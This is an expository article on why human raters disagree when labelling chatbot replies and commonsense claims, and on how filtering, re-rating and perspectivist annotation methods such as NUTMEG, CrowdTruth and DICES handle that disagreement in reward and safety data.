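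*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) breaks the same ratings down by type of claim. Facts scored 9.38 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. Claims about the physical world, such as "You are likely to find a shirt in closet", scored higher than claims about social life. Literal statements scored higher than figures of speech, and descriptions of everyday experience scored higher than abstract rules.

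Abstract claims therefore did worse here, although abstract words had made raters more lenient about Wikipedia events. The results probably differ because the questions did. A person can call "Justice without force is powerless" plausible if they find some reading on which it makes sense, but to agree with it they have to believe it. A sensibleness rating that also penalises factual errors, like the one Google used for LaMDA, partly measures both, so it could produce either pattern.

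The scores of individual claims are only moderately reliable. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two random halves, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.60 on average. The full panel is twice the size of each half, and the standard correction for this gives the full scores a reliability of about 0.75. That is adequate for comparing groups of several hundred claims, but a difference between two claims may only reflect who happened to rate them.

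Whiting and Watts also asked how many beliefs a group of people shares. Liu (2024), in the slides *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, reports that in a sample of 50 claims, the largest group sharing the same beliefs about a quarter of them contained about 8% of people. Almost nobody shared the same beliefs about half of them. These numbers depend on a statistical model's predictions of how each person would have answered claims they didn't see. They also make disagreement seem greater than it is, because small differences add up across claims. If 90% of people agreed with each of 25 claims, independently of their other answers, only 7% would agree with all 25.

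Personal background explained little of the variation. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an article from the researchers' lab at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that people of different races and political leanings differed little in what they considered common sense. Skill at inferring other people's thoughts mattered more, according to Penn Today, the university's news site. Balancing a panel by age or politics may therefore do little to capture disagreement about claims like these. The researchers told the site that studying other cultures would be a logical next step, so their result doesn't rule out larger differences between countries.

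People are also poor at noticing that others disagree with them. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, which examined what people mean by words for animals and politicians, found that participants expected about two thirds of others to share their answer at most levels of actual agreement. Even when almost nobody gave the same answer, most participants thought they were in the majority. How well people predict others' views depends on the topic. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* shows that people consistently overestimate how many others agree with religious statements, while their estimates for technical topics are almost exact on average. Asking one rater whether an item is controversial therefore can't replace asking several raters about the item.

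### When researchers add raters or context

A small panel can split by chance, so disagreement among five or ten people might disappear in a larger group. Two studies tested this with natural language inference, in which raters read one sentence and judge whether a second follows from it.

In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's version (*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, 2019), raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, which is close to a plausibility judgment. The researchers took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including the one Zhang and colleagues built with their five-point plausibility scale, and had 50 people rate each pair. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

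If people disagree only because of random error, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings of each pair, fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several, and compared how well each model predicted the ten ratings. Most pairs needed only one curve. But for 20% of pairs, the second model gave more than a fifth of the weight to a second curve, and where it used extra curves, they usually improved its predictions of the ten ratings. Pairs from Zhang and colleagues' dataset varied the most, though not by a wide margin.

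Some of these splits came from people understanding words differently. For instance, people disagreed about whether swatting has to be forceful and whether an event must have happened if someone confesses to it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. They showed raters either two single words, two full sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, raters who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one might or might not involve the other. When raters saw a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that the sentence about picnicking was false, while a smaller group remained neutral.

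Fatigue from reading longer texts could make ratings more erratic, but it should scatter them rather than split them into clusters, and the researchers found more evidence of separate clusters for sentences than for words. That evidence did not increase further for paragraphs, so fatigue could explain the rise in variance from sentences to paragraphs. Chatbot raters often read long conversations, and this experiment gives no reason to expect the extra context to make them agree.

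In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 ratings for each of 4,645 existing items to create a dataset called ChaosNLI. For about a third of the items, raters read the beginning and end of a story and chose the likelier of two explanations, which is a direct comparison of plausibility. For the rest, they read a short text and chose whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

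| Task and source | Items | Original ratings per item | Items whose majority answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier explanation (αNLI) | 1,532 | 1 | 10.64% |
| Correct, incorrect or neither (SNLI) | 1,514 | 5 | 24.97% |
| Correct, incorrect or neither (MNLI) | 1,599 | 5 | 31.77% |

The two higher rates don't describe typical items, because Nie and colleagues deliberately chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The changes amount to 3.78% and 5.08% of the full sets from which they drew these items. The true rates for the full sets would be somewhat higher, because nobody re-rated the remaining items.

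A changed majority also doesn't show that people are divided, since the first panel may just have been too small. Suppose a question has two possible answers and we know nothing in advance about how popular each one is. If five people vote three to two, there is still a 34% chance that most people would choose the answer that got two votes. For example, one ChaosNLI item describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five raters had said it was definitely correct that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters agreed that the text left this open.

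On other items, the split remained even with more raters. One text describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and raters judged the statement that the person "is falling to safety". The 100 new raters divided 50 to 50 between "definitely correct" and "neither".

The story items give the best idea of how common such splits are, since Nie and colleagues re-rated all of them without selecting for disagreement. On most of them, raters were either almost unanimous or close to evenly divided. A fixed number of raters per item is inefficient for data like this, because a few raters are enough to confirm the easy items but the contested ones need many more.

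### Culturally specific content

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five regions of India 611 open-ended questions about everyday customs, such as the most common gift for new parents. They recorded a regional answer when at least four of the five people gave equivalent replies. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and the answers matched across regions on 52 of those, or 39.4%.

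Agreement varied by subject. Across all questions in the final set, including those on which some region had no clear answer, all five regions agreed on 22.6% of questions about traffic and transport but only 1.8% of those about festivals and rituals. For example, when asked about harvest games, people in the south named the bull-taming sport jallikattu, while people in central India named kite flying.

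People also disagreed within regions. Across 611 questions and five regions, people from the same region reached a common answer in just 1,630 of 3,055 cases (53%). The researchers' strict definition of agreement between regions also lowered the 39.4% figure. For example, they treated "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations.

These numbers probably overstate disagreement about plausibility, because open questions ask what people usually do, not what they could believe. Someone who names jallikattu may still find it plausible that people elsewhere fly kites. Disagreement about plausibility is more likely when raters don't know the custom at all, because an accurate answer about another region could then seem odd to them.

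Larger international surveys have measured social norms instead of plausibility. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate various behaviours were. One concern they could choose was that a behaviour "lacks sense", which is close to judging whether it is sensible. The researchers averaged the appropriateness ratings within each society, typically over about 54 people, so the averages can show differences between societies but not disagreement within them. On average, 70% of a society's sample were students, who probably disagree with one another less than the general public does.

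*Whose Norms?* (2026) examined disagreement within countries and found that people agreed least about scenarios from their own country. It suggests that familiarity makes norms seem more nuanced and negotiable. The scenario's country and the rater's country explained more of the variation than age or gender did. If plausibility judgments follow the same pattern, developers who recruit local raters for local content will get better-informed answers but more split votes.

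## When is disagreement information, and when is it error?

Suppose a traveller tells a chatbot that their flight lands at midnight and asks how to get home. The chatbot replies, "The last tram leaves at half past, so you should make it." Three of five raters call this sensible and two don't. A rater who disagrees may know that the airport has no tram, take "half past" to mean half past eleven, or expect a sensible reply to mention taxis in case the flight is late. A rater might also object on principle to a chatbot giving reassurance that it can't back up. Some raters click without reading, or have no opinion and pick an answer because the form requires one.

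A majority vote discards all of these dissenting answers. A careless click should be discarded, but the missing tram is the most useful thing anyone on the panel noticed. The recorded vote is three to two in every case, so researchers need other evidence to find out why the panel split.

### Six causes of a split vote

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The item is ambiguous | Reword it to allow only one reading | Raters converge |
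| Raters know different things | Ask for reasons, then show everyone the missing fact | Raters converge once they know it |
| Raters understand the question differently | Ask what they took it to mean, or compare groups across many items | Each rater is consistent, but they apply different criteria |
| Raters have different values | Ask for reasons and compare groups | The split remains after raters agree on the facts and the question |
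| A rater wasn't paying attention | Repeat items, swap the order of the responses, add items with obvious answers | The rater contradicts themselves, favours one side of the screen or fails the obvious items |
| A rater has no opinion | Repeat items and offer an "unsure" option | The rater's answers change, or they choose "unsure" |

Repeated items are especially useful because they show whether raters hold different but stable views or are each unsure. Suppose 60% of the answers to an item are "sensible". Either 60% of raters always give that answer and 40% never do, or every rater is unsure and gives it 60% of the time. The soft label is 0.6 in both cases, and two randomly chosen raters will disagree 48% of the time. But if the same rater answers twice, the chance that the two answers differ is zero in the first case and 48% in the second.

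When raters see the same item twice, they may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two appearances. They also point out that repeating items can't detect whether raters interpret a criterion differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet both can repeat their answers perfectly.

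Finding such differences requires interviews or an analysis by group. One such analysis, differential item functioning, compares members of two groups who give similar scores overall. If they still answer one item differently, the groups probably understand it differently.

Raters' explanations can also help separate errors from valid disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) used them this way for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, as described in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025). The method takes extra work, and researchers can't apply it to existing datasets that lack explanations.

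### Raters who contradict themselves

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964 the political scientist Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same happens in reward data, and developers should check whether a rating reflects any preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

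The researchers looked for contradictions in two datasets, neither of which measures plausibility. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies by how much they like them, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. Both use scales of about 100 points. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

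Both percentages need qualification. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts and identical replies, so some of the other score differences may have been justified. The result also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. In an appendix, they apply the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and find 55% of them inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which up to 100 people rated. For four of those pairs, the researchers expected a careful rater to score one prompt as more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results were differences of more than 15 points in the expected direction.

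The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are a fairer test of whether wording matters. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Differences of more than 30 points were more common for the two technical pairs (24% and 22%) than for a harmless pair of questions about bank executives (5%), so lack of technical knowledge may explain some of them.

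Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which a person had given different scores to the same reply from the same model, and sorted these contradictions into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | A friendly reply to "Hello", which one person scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, from whatever comes to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
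| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

They recommend training on genuine preferences and excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. For constructed preferences, they recommend improving how the question is asked, and for artifacts, fixing the task or screening the raters.

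The counts don't show how common each type is. The researchers selected only contradictory ratings, so they left out the consistent ones, where most genuine preferences should be. They also inferred the raters' states of mind from the content of the items, without asking the raters. For example, they classified all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of a preference that such scores might express. The person who scored the reply to "Hello" may have had no opinion, or may have been unsure what the scale meant for a greeting.

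### Does removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But this filter didn't use repeated items. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from that rater's scores.

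A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives five self-harm prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may be distinguishing carefully between them, yet will tend to look less consistent than one who gives all five about 90.

Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes labels more permissive. Some of this apparent permissiveness may come from finer judgment, since the rater in the example who distinguishes between prompts averages 60, while the one who doesn't averages 90.

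The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. In a simulation, the researchers drew panels of five raters and compared their majority labels with those from the full pool. Labels flipped for 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent ones. Those 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If that is where the figure comes from, removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of labels. Some labels would flip with any half of the raters, because the majority on close items often changes from one panel of five to another, and the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen halves.

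They didn't train a reward model on the filtered data either, and they call its effect on reward models an open question. Their evidence shows that some people give very different scores to the same text, but not how much of the disagreement in reward data comes from such people, or that this filter finds them.

The repeated-item test is cheap, however. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, and they suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Developers can't easily replace the test by screening raters on background, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency measure.

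### Did the raters read the text?

A contradictory score doesn't show whether the rater read the reply properly. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected direct evidence of what raters read by blurring the text, so that raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Each of 300 raters compared ten pairs of chatbot replies and chose the more helpful reply in each pair. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

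In 54% of trials, raters re-read a section. They re-read the reply they eventually chose more often (38%) than the one they rejected (25%), which suggests that many were checking a decision they had nearly made. They also tended to skip the later parts of replies, so a mistake near the end of a long reply could split a panel between those who reached it and those who stopped earlier.

Raters who re-read replies tended to agree with one another more, as one would expect if careless reading causes some of the disagreement. But longer reading times and more movement between sections went with lower agreement, and de Langis and colleagues interpret both behaviors as signs of uncertainty. A developer who discarded slow answers as low quality could therefore remove careful judgments of difficult items.

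These are only correlations, and they concern helpfulness. Easy pairs might both change how raters read and make them agree more, without one causing the other. Reading records could still help interpret an individual dissent. If a rater never uncovered the sentence that the other raters objected to, their disagreement tells us little about whether the reply makes sense. Low coverage alone is a weaker sign of error, since a rater can reasonably reject a rambling reply without finishing it.

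### Removing careless answers but keeping group differences

Most datasets contain neither repeated items nor reading records. Statisticians have long tried to identify careless raters from the labels alone, by looking for people who often disagree with everyone else. MACE, a widely used model from 2013, assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how often each rater ignores it. If a minority of raters consistently judges items differently from the majority, MACE will tend to misclassify them as careless.

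Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to avoid this mistake. It needs to know which group each rater belongs to, such as an age group, and it assumes that labels arise as follows:

1. Each item has one true label per group, so a message can be polite to one group and impolite to another.
2. Each rater has a competence, θ, which is the probability that they answer any given item in earnest.
3. A rater who answers in earnest gives their own group's label.
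4. A rater who doesn't answer in earnest picks a label according to a personal habit, such as choosing at random or usually clicking "yes".

A fitting procedure then finds the group labels, competences and habits that best explain the recorded answers. Raters who often match their own group get a high θ, even if their group often disagrees with the majority.

Suppose three visitors and two locals judge the tram reply, and only one of the locals says it isn't sensible. From other items, the model has estimated θ at 0.8 for that local and for each visitor, but at 0.2 for the other local. If careless raters choose between the two labels at random, the probability that a rater gives their group's label is

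θ + (1 − θ) × 0.5,

which is 0.9 for the competent raters and 0.6 for the careless local. If the locals' true label is "not sensible", the probability of the two locals' answers is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it is "sensible", the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Starting from even odds, NUTMEG would put the probability that locals find the reply not sensible at 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%. A model with only one true label for everyone would combine all five answers and be 99% sure that the reply is sensible.

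Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 500 items, five labels per item, and 150 raters, 20% of whom belonged to a minority group. As they increased the share of items on which the groups disagreed, MACE and four other methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of raters' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The test favoured NUTMEG because the researchers generated the data using its own assumptions.

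Small groups remained a problem. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on a group's labels when the group made up 30% of the raters, but even 15 weren't enough when it made up 10%. With five randomly chosen raters per item, 59% of items would have no rater from a 10% group. NUTMEG also overestimated how often groups disagree when true disagreement was very rare, so a small estimated difference between groups may not be real.

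The researchers then used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness to train classifiers, which predicted how new raters from each group would answer. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels made better predictions than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw answers. For offensiveness, the choice of labels made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues suggest that disagreement about offensiveness in these data didn't depend on the raters' group.

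Plausibility may have the same problem, since Whiting and Watts found that personal background explained little about which claims people considered common sense. NUTMEG also treats any departure from the group's label as an answer given without trying. If the only rater who knew about the missing tram belonged to no relevant group, the model would count their correct answer as careless.

### Experts with different standards

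Recruiting experts should reduce errors that come from ignorance or lack of interest. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also produces agreement. Three psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, including correctness, relevance, empathy and potential harm, to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings.

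The psychiatrists still agreed poorly with one another. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on ADHD.

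The widest gap was on a scale for how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Random carelessness doesn't produce such a regular pattern.

In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said they gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. An average of their scores would represent neither standard.

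Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters disagreed about values. The raters also disagreed partly about what the question meant, and a better form could separate the two disagreements. It could ask whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, which raters would probably agree on, and then ask separately whether the reply should state this.

The case also shows a risk in statistical corrections for rating scales. The mixed models that Taylor and colleagues recommend would treat the stricter psychiatrist's low scores largely as a personal habit and remove their effect. Only the interview revealed that the scores came from a considered standard. In a preference pair, the same standard would have no effect when neither reply included the reminder.

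Three people are too few to show how common such disagreements are among psychiatrists. The paper also describes the two harm scales inconsistently. In one place 5 is the best score, and in another, higher scores mean more harm. This casts doubt on the claim that the strictest psychiatrist also considered the replies the most dangerous, but it doesn't affect the scale for an AI's limits.

### The case for filtering

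Developers who filter out disagreement get better reward models, which may seem surprising if disagreement contains so much information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence for this. A team at Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model they tested, almost nine times larger, averaged 73.8.

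Human raters began the curation, following detailed guidelines for each pair of replies. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. If a rater couldn't tell which reply was better, the team discarded the pair. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that humans had checked. The team also trained a reward model on human-checked pairs alone and used it to filter the millions of remaining pairs. A pair could pass without relabelling if its original label matched both this model's prediction and that of either the language models or a second reward model.

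Adding more data didn't make up for poor labels. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs steadily raised the scores. The team also improved the reward model by reversing the labels of some discarded pairs and adding them back. People who checked a sample of these reversals agreed with 92% of them.

Liu and colleagues also report that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn spurious cues, such as the format of the text. This may be because opposing votes cancel out. If half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, length no longer predicts the choice, so training gives more weight to whatever still does, even if that is only the use of bullet points. But the observation came from initial experiments, and the team gave no numbers. They left it out of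 the main paper because they hadn't studied it enough.

The team compared three ways of using human raters by starting from a reward model that scored 71.0 and adding pairs checked in each way. The comparison suggests where the gains from curation came from.

| What the raters had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No added pairs | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two replies | 71.4 |
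| Also a description of the task and what a good reply needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full guidelines | 74.2 |

The gain from unaided raters was only 0.4 points, less than the difference of up to 0.6 points the team found between the three sets of pairs before anyone checked them. Most of the improvement came from giving raters better information and a clearer question. These measures deal with ignorance and differing interpretations without requiring anyone to overrule a minority's values.

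The data also suited this approach. The team estimated that about 75% of the pairs were objective, meaning that one reply was better regardless of taste, and that only 6% were highly controversial. Raters gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs. Most of the benchmarks count one reply in each comparison as correct, so ignoring a legitimate minority view doesn't lower a reward model's score on them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines "may not fully capture minority preferences".

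### When to filter and when to keep the split

Filtering is right when someone can check the answer and the dissenting raters got it wrong. Suppose most raters accept a chatbot's reply about a tram and two reject it. If the timetable confirms the reply, a developer loses little by discarding a rejection from a rater who thought the reply was false. If the timetable shows no such tram, the majority's votes are the errors. Skywork's procedure could catch this because its raters look things up, but a majority vote or a rule that discards contested items could not.

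It also makes sense to remove answers from people who contradict themselves on clear items or who haven't read the relevant text. But developers should do this before they measure disagreement. If they use disagreement to decide which answers to remove, they will lose answers from well-informed dissenters too.

Keeping the split is right if raters give the same answers when asked again, understand the question the same way, have the same facts and still disagree. The psychiatrists' views on what an AI should disclose come close to meeting these conditions. Perspectivist annotation, which keeps every rater's judgment, is designed for such cases, but it also preserves careless clicks unless someone checks for them.

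When raters disagree because they understand the question differently, the remedy is to change the question. Neither filtering out their disagreement nor keeping it solves the problem. Sensibleness ratings are especially prone to differing interpretations because Google's question for Meena and LaMDA also covered factual accuracy. Two raters who agreed about a reply's faults could still label it differently if only one remembered that factual errors count.

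Disagreement is hardest to interpret when a rater gives different answers to the same question. If a rater changes their mind about a reply to "Hello", the developer has probably learned nothing about that reply. But a rater who wavers over whether a strange excuse is believable may be responding accurately to a borderline excuse. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this point when they say that a rater who prefers one reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. A graded plausibility scale would help to separate the two situations, because a rater who finds the excuse borderline could give it 3 out of 5 both times instead of switching between yes and no.

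## What does perspectivist annotation change?

Perspectivist annotation keeps every rater's answer, including the dissent that is lost when a developer stores only the majority answer. The developer can still take a majority vote later. The main expense is making the answers worth storing, which takes larger panels, clearer instructions and some knowledge of who the raters are.

### From CrowdTruth to strong perspectivism

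An early version of the idea came from work on medical texts in *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015). Raters read sentences and chose the relation that each one expressed between two terms, such as "treats" or "causes". They disagreed about a sentence saying that a shortage of antibiotics leads people to use DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it. All the raters chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first line of treatment. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement shows how clearly a sentence expresses a relation.

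Their method, CrowdTruth, counts how many raters chose each relation and gives each relation the score

votes for the relation ÷ √(sum of the squared votes for every relation).

A sentence's clarity is its highest score for any relation. If everyone picks the same relation, clarity is 1. For one sentence, four raters chose "causes", three chose "associated with" and four chose "other", so clarity is 4 / √(16 + 9 + 16), or about 0.62. Aroyo and Welty gave clearer sentences more weight in training. They also treated a relation's score as the probability that the sentence expresses it. This is questionable because "causes" scores 0.62 in the example, but at least ten people read the sentence, so no more than 40% of them chose it. A soft label would use that share instead.

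*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) calls the general approach data perspectivism and distinguishes two versions. In weak perspectivism, developers collect several labels for each item and combine them into one. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels through training or evaluation. By this definition, Google's five-person panels for LaMDA were already weakly perspectivist.

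Weak perspectivism can discard much of the disagreement among raters. One method Basile and colleagues list is to ask at least 12 raters, keep the majority's label if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise drop the item. With 12 raters and the usual 5% threshold, at least 10 must agree. A reply that 70% of people find sensible would pass this test about a quarter of the time.

The line between weak and strong perspectivism isn't sharp. Basile and colleagues describe copying an item once for each vote as strong perspectivism in their text, but list it as weak in their table of methods. "Strong" seems more accurate, since training on the copies has the same effect as training on a soft label.

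### Whom to recruit and what to ask them

If every item has one correct label, any competent rater will do, but otherwise a developer must decide whose judgments to collect. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a range from "democratic" projects, which give everyone's view equal weight, to "expert-driven" ones, which consult only people who know the subject, including from lived experience. Developers who use a majority vote give all raters equal weight, often without having decided to.

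Projects must also choose whether raters should give their own opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls instructions descriptive if they invite personal judgment and prescriptive if they ask raters to apply someone else's rule. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive instructions, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

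| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group agreed no better than the first, so the detailed guidelines explain the second group's higher agreement. The experiment was about hate speech, but it is also relevant to sensibleness. Google told Meena's raters to use common sense, which is descriptive, but also to fail anything factually wrong, which is prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues warn that such mixtures produce data that neither captures the raters' range of opinions nor reflects one consistent standard.

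High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Aroyo and Welty describe a 2002 project whose guidelines told raters to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital. Raters who follow such a rule will agree on an answer that many ordinary readers would reject.

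Context also affects judgments. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it matched the description. Raters should therefore know how their labels will be used. For prescriptive projects, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) also recommends storing the guidelines behind each label with the label.

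### How many raters, and what to keep about them

Most projects use three to five raters per item. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers stabilised at 15 to 20 raters, but they added up the answers across 30 sentences, so a single sentence may need more. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing opinion on each item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds.

Basile and colleagues recommend asking raters how confident they are and reporting their expertise, pay and instructions. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) also records raters' values and beliefs as well as their demographics. Fleisig and colleagues recommend releasing datasets with individual labels where possible, the number of items each person labelled, and an explanation of how the developers selected and removed raters. Without those details, later users can't tell whether high agreement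 reflects agreement among the public or the way the developers screened raters.

### DICES, a safety dataset with over 100 raters per conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) followed many of these recommendations in *DICES Dataset*. They asked large panels to judge a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe answer. One set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of these raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups.

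Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104. They released the individual answers with an anonymous rater number, demographic details and response times, so anyone can apply a different aggregation rule to the same answers.

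The choice of rule matters a great deal. Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. Aroyo and colleagues also report that diverse panels disagree much more and that some demographic traits matter more than others. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) found that traits work in combination, and that race and gender interact most strongly among South Asian and East Asian women.

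In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. At those rates, most members of a five-person panel would call the reply unsafe 25% of the time if the panel were all White and 83% of the time if it were all Black. Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

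These are safety judgments, and raters may divide differently over plausibility. But the raters also reported whether each conversation was comprehensible and whether they knew the topic. Comprehensibility is close to sensibleness, so researchers could use the released answers to study how it relates to familiarity with the topic.

### Models that predict individual raters

When a dataset links answers to people, a model can learn to predict what each person would say. One design begins with a shared text encoder, a neural network that turns the text into a list of numbers, h. Each rater then has a separate output layer that converts h into probabilities for that rater's answer. Training minimises

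−log P(rater j's actual answer | h, rater j's layer),

summed over the items that each rater labelled. The encoder learns from everyone, while each output layer learns only from one person.

Giving each rater a separate output layer works badly when people label few items. Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, tried it on four datasets of hateful, sexist, abusive or offensive language from the Learning with Disagreements shared task, a research competition. On all four, it predicted soft labels less accurately than a model with a single output. In the dataset of offensive tweets, more than 800 raters had labelled between 1 and 1,988 items each, and one label can't train an output layer. But the design also did poorly on a dataset in which three raters labelled everything, possibly because it had only 657 training items. Vitsakis and colleagues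 still favour the approach because it shows who would object as well as how many.

The other design replaces the separate layers with a learned vector for each rater, e, which is a short list of numbers describing how that person tends to answer. A shared network combines it with the text:

P(answer | h, e) = softmax(φ(h, e)),

where φ is the shared network and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. Raters who answer alike can end up with similar vectors, so the model can use one person's labels to improve its predictions for another. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed over 110 works and found that the most successful models share information between raters in some such way, while still allowing them to differ.

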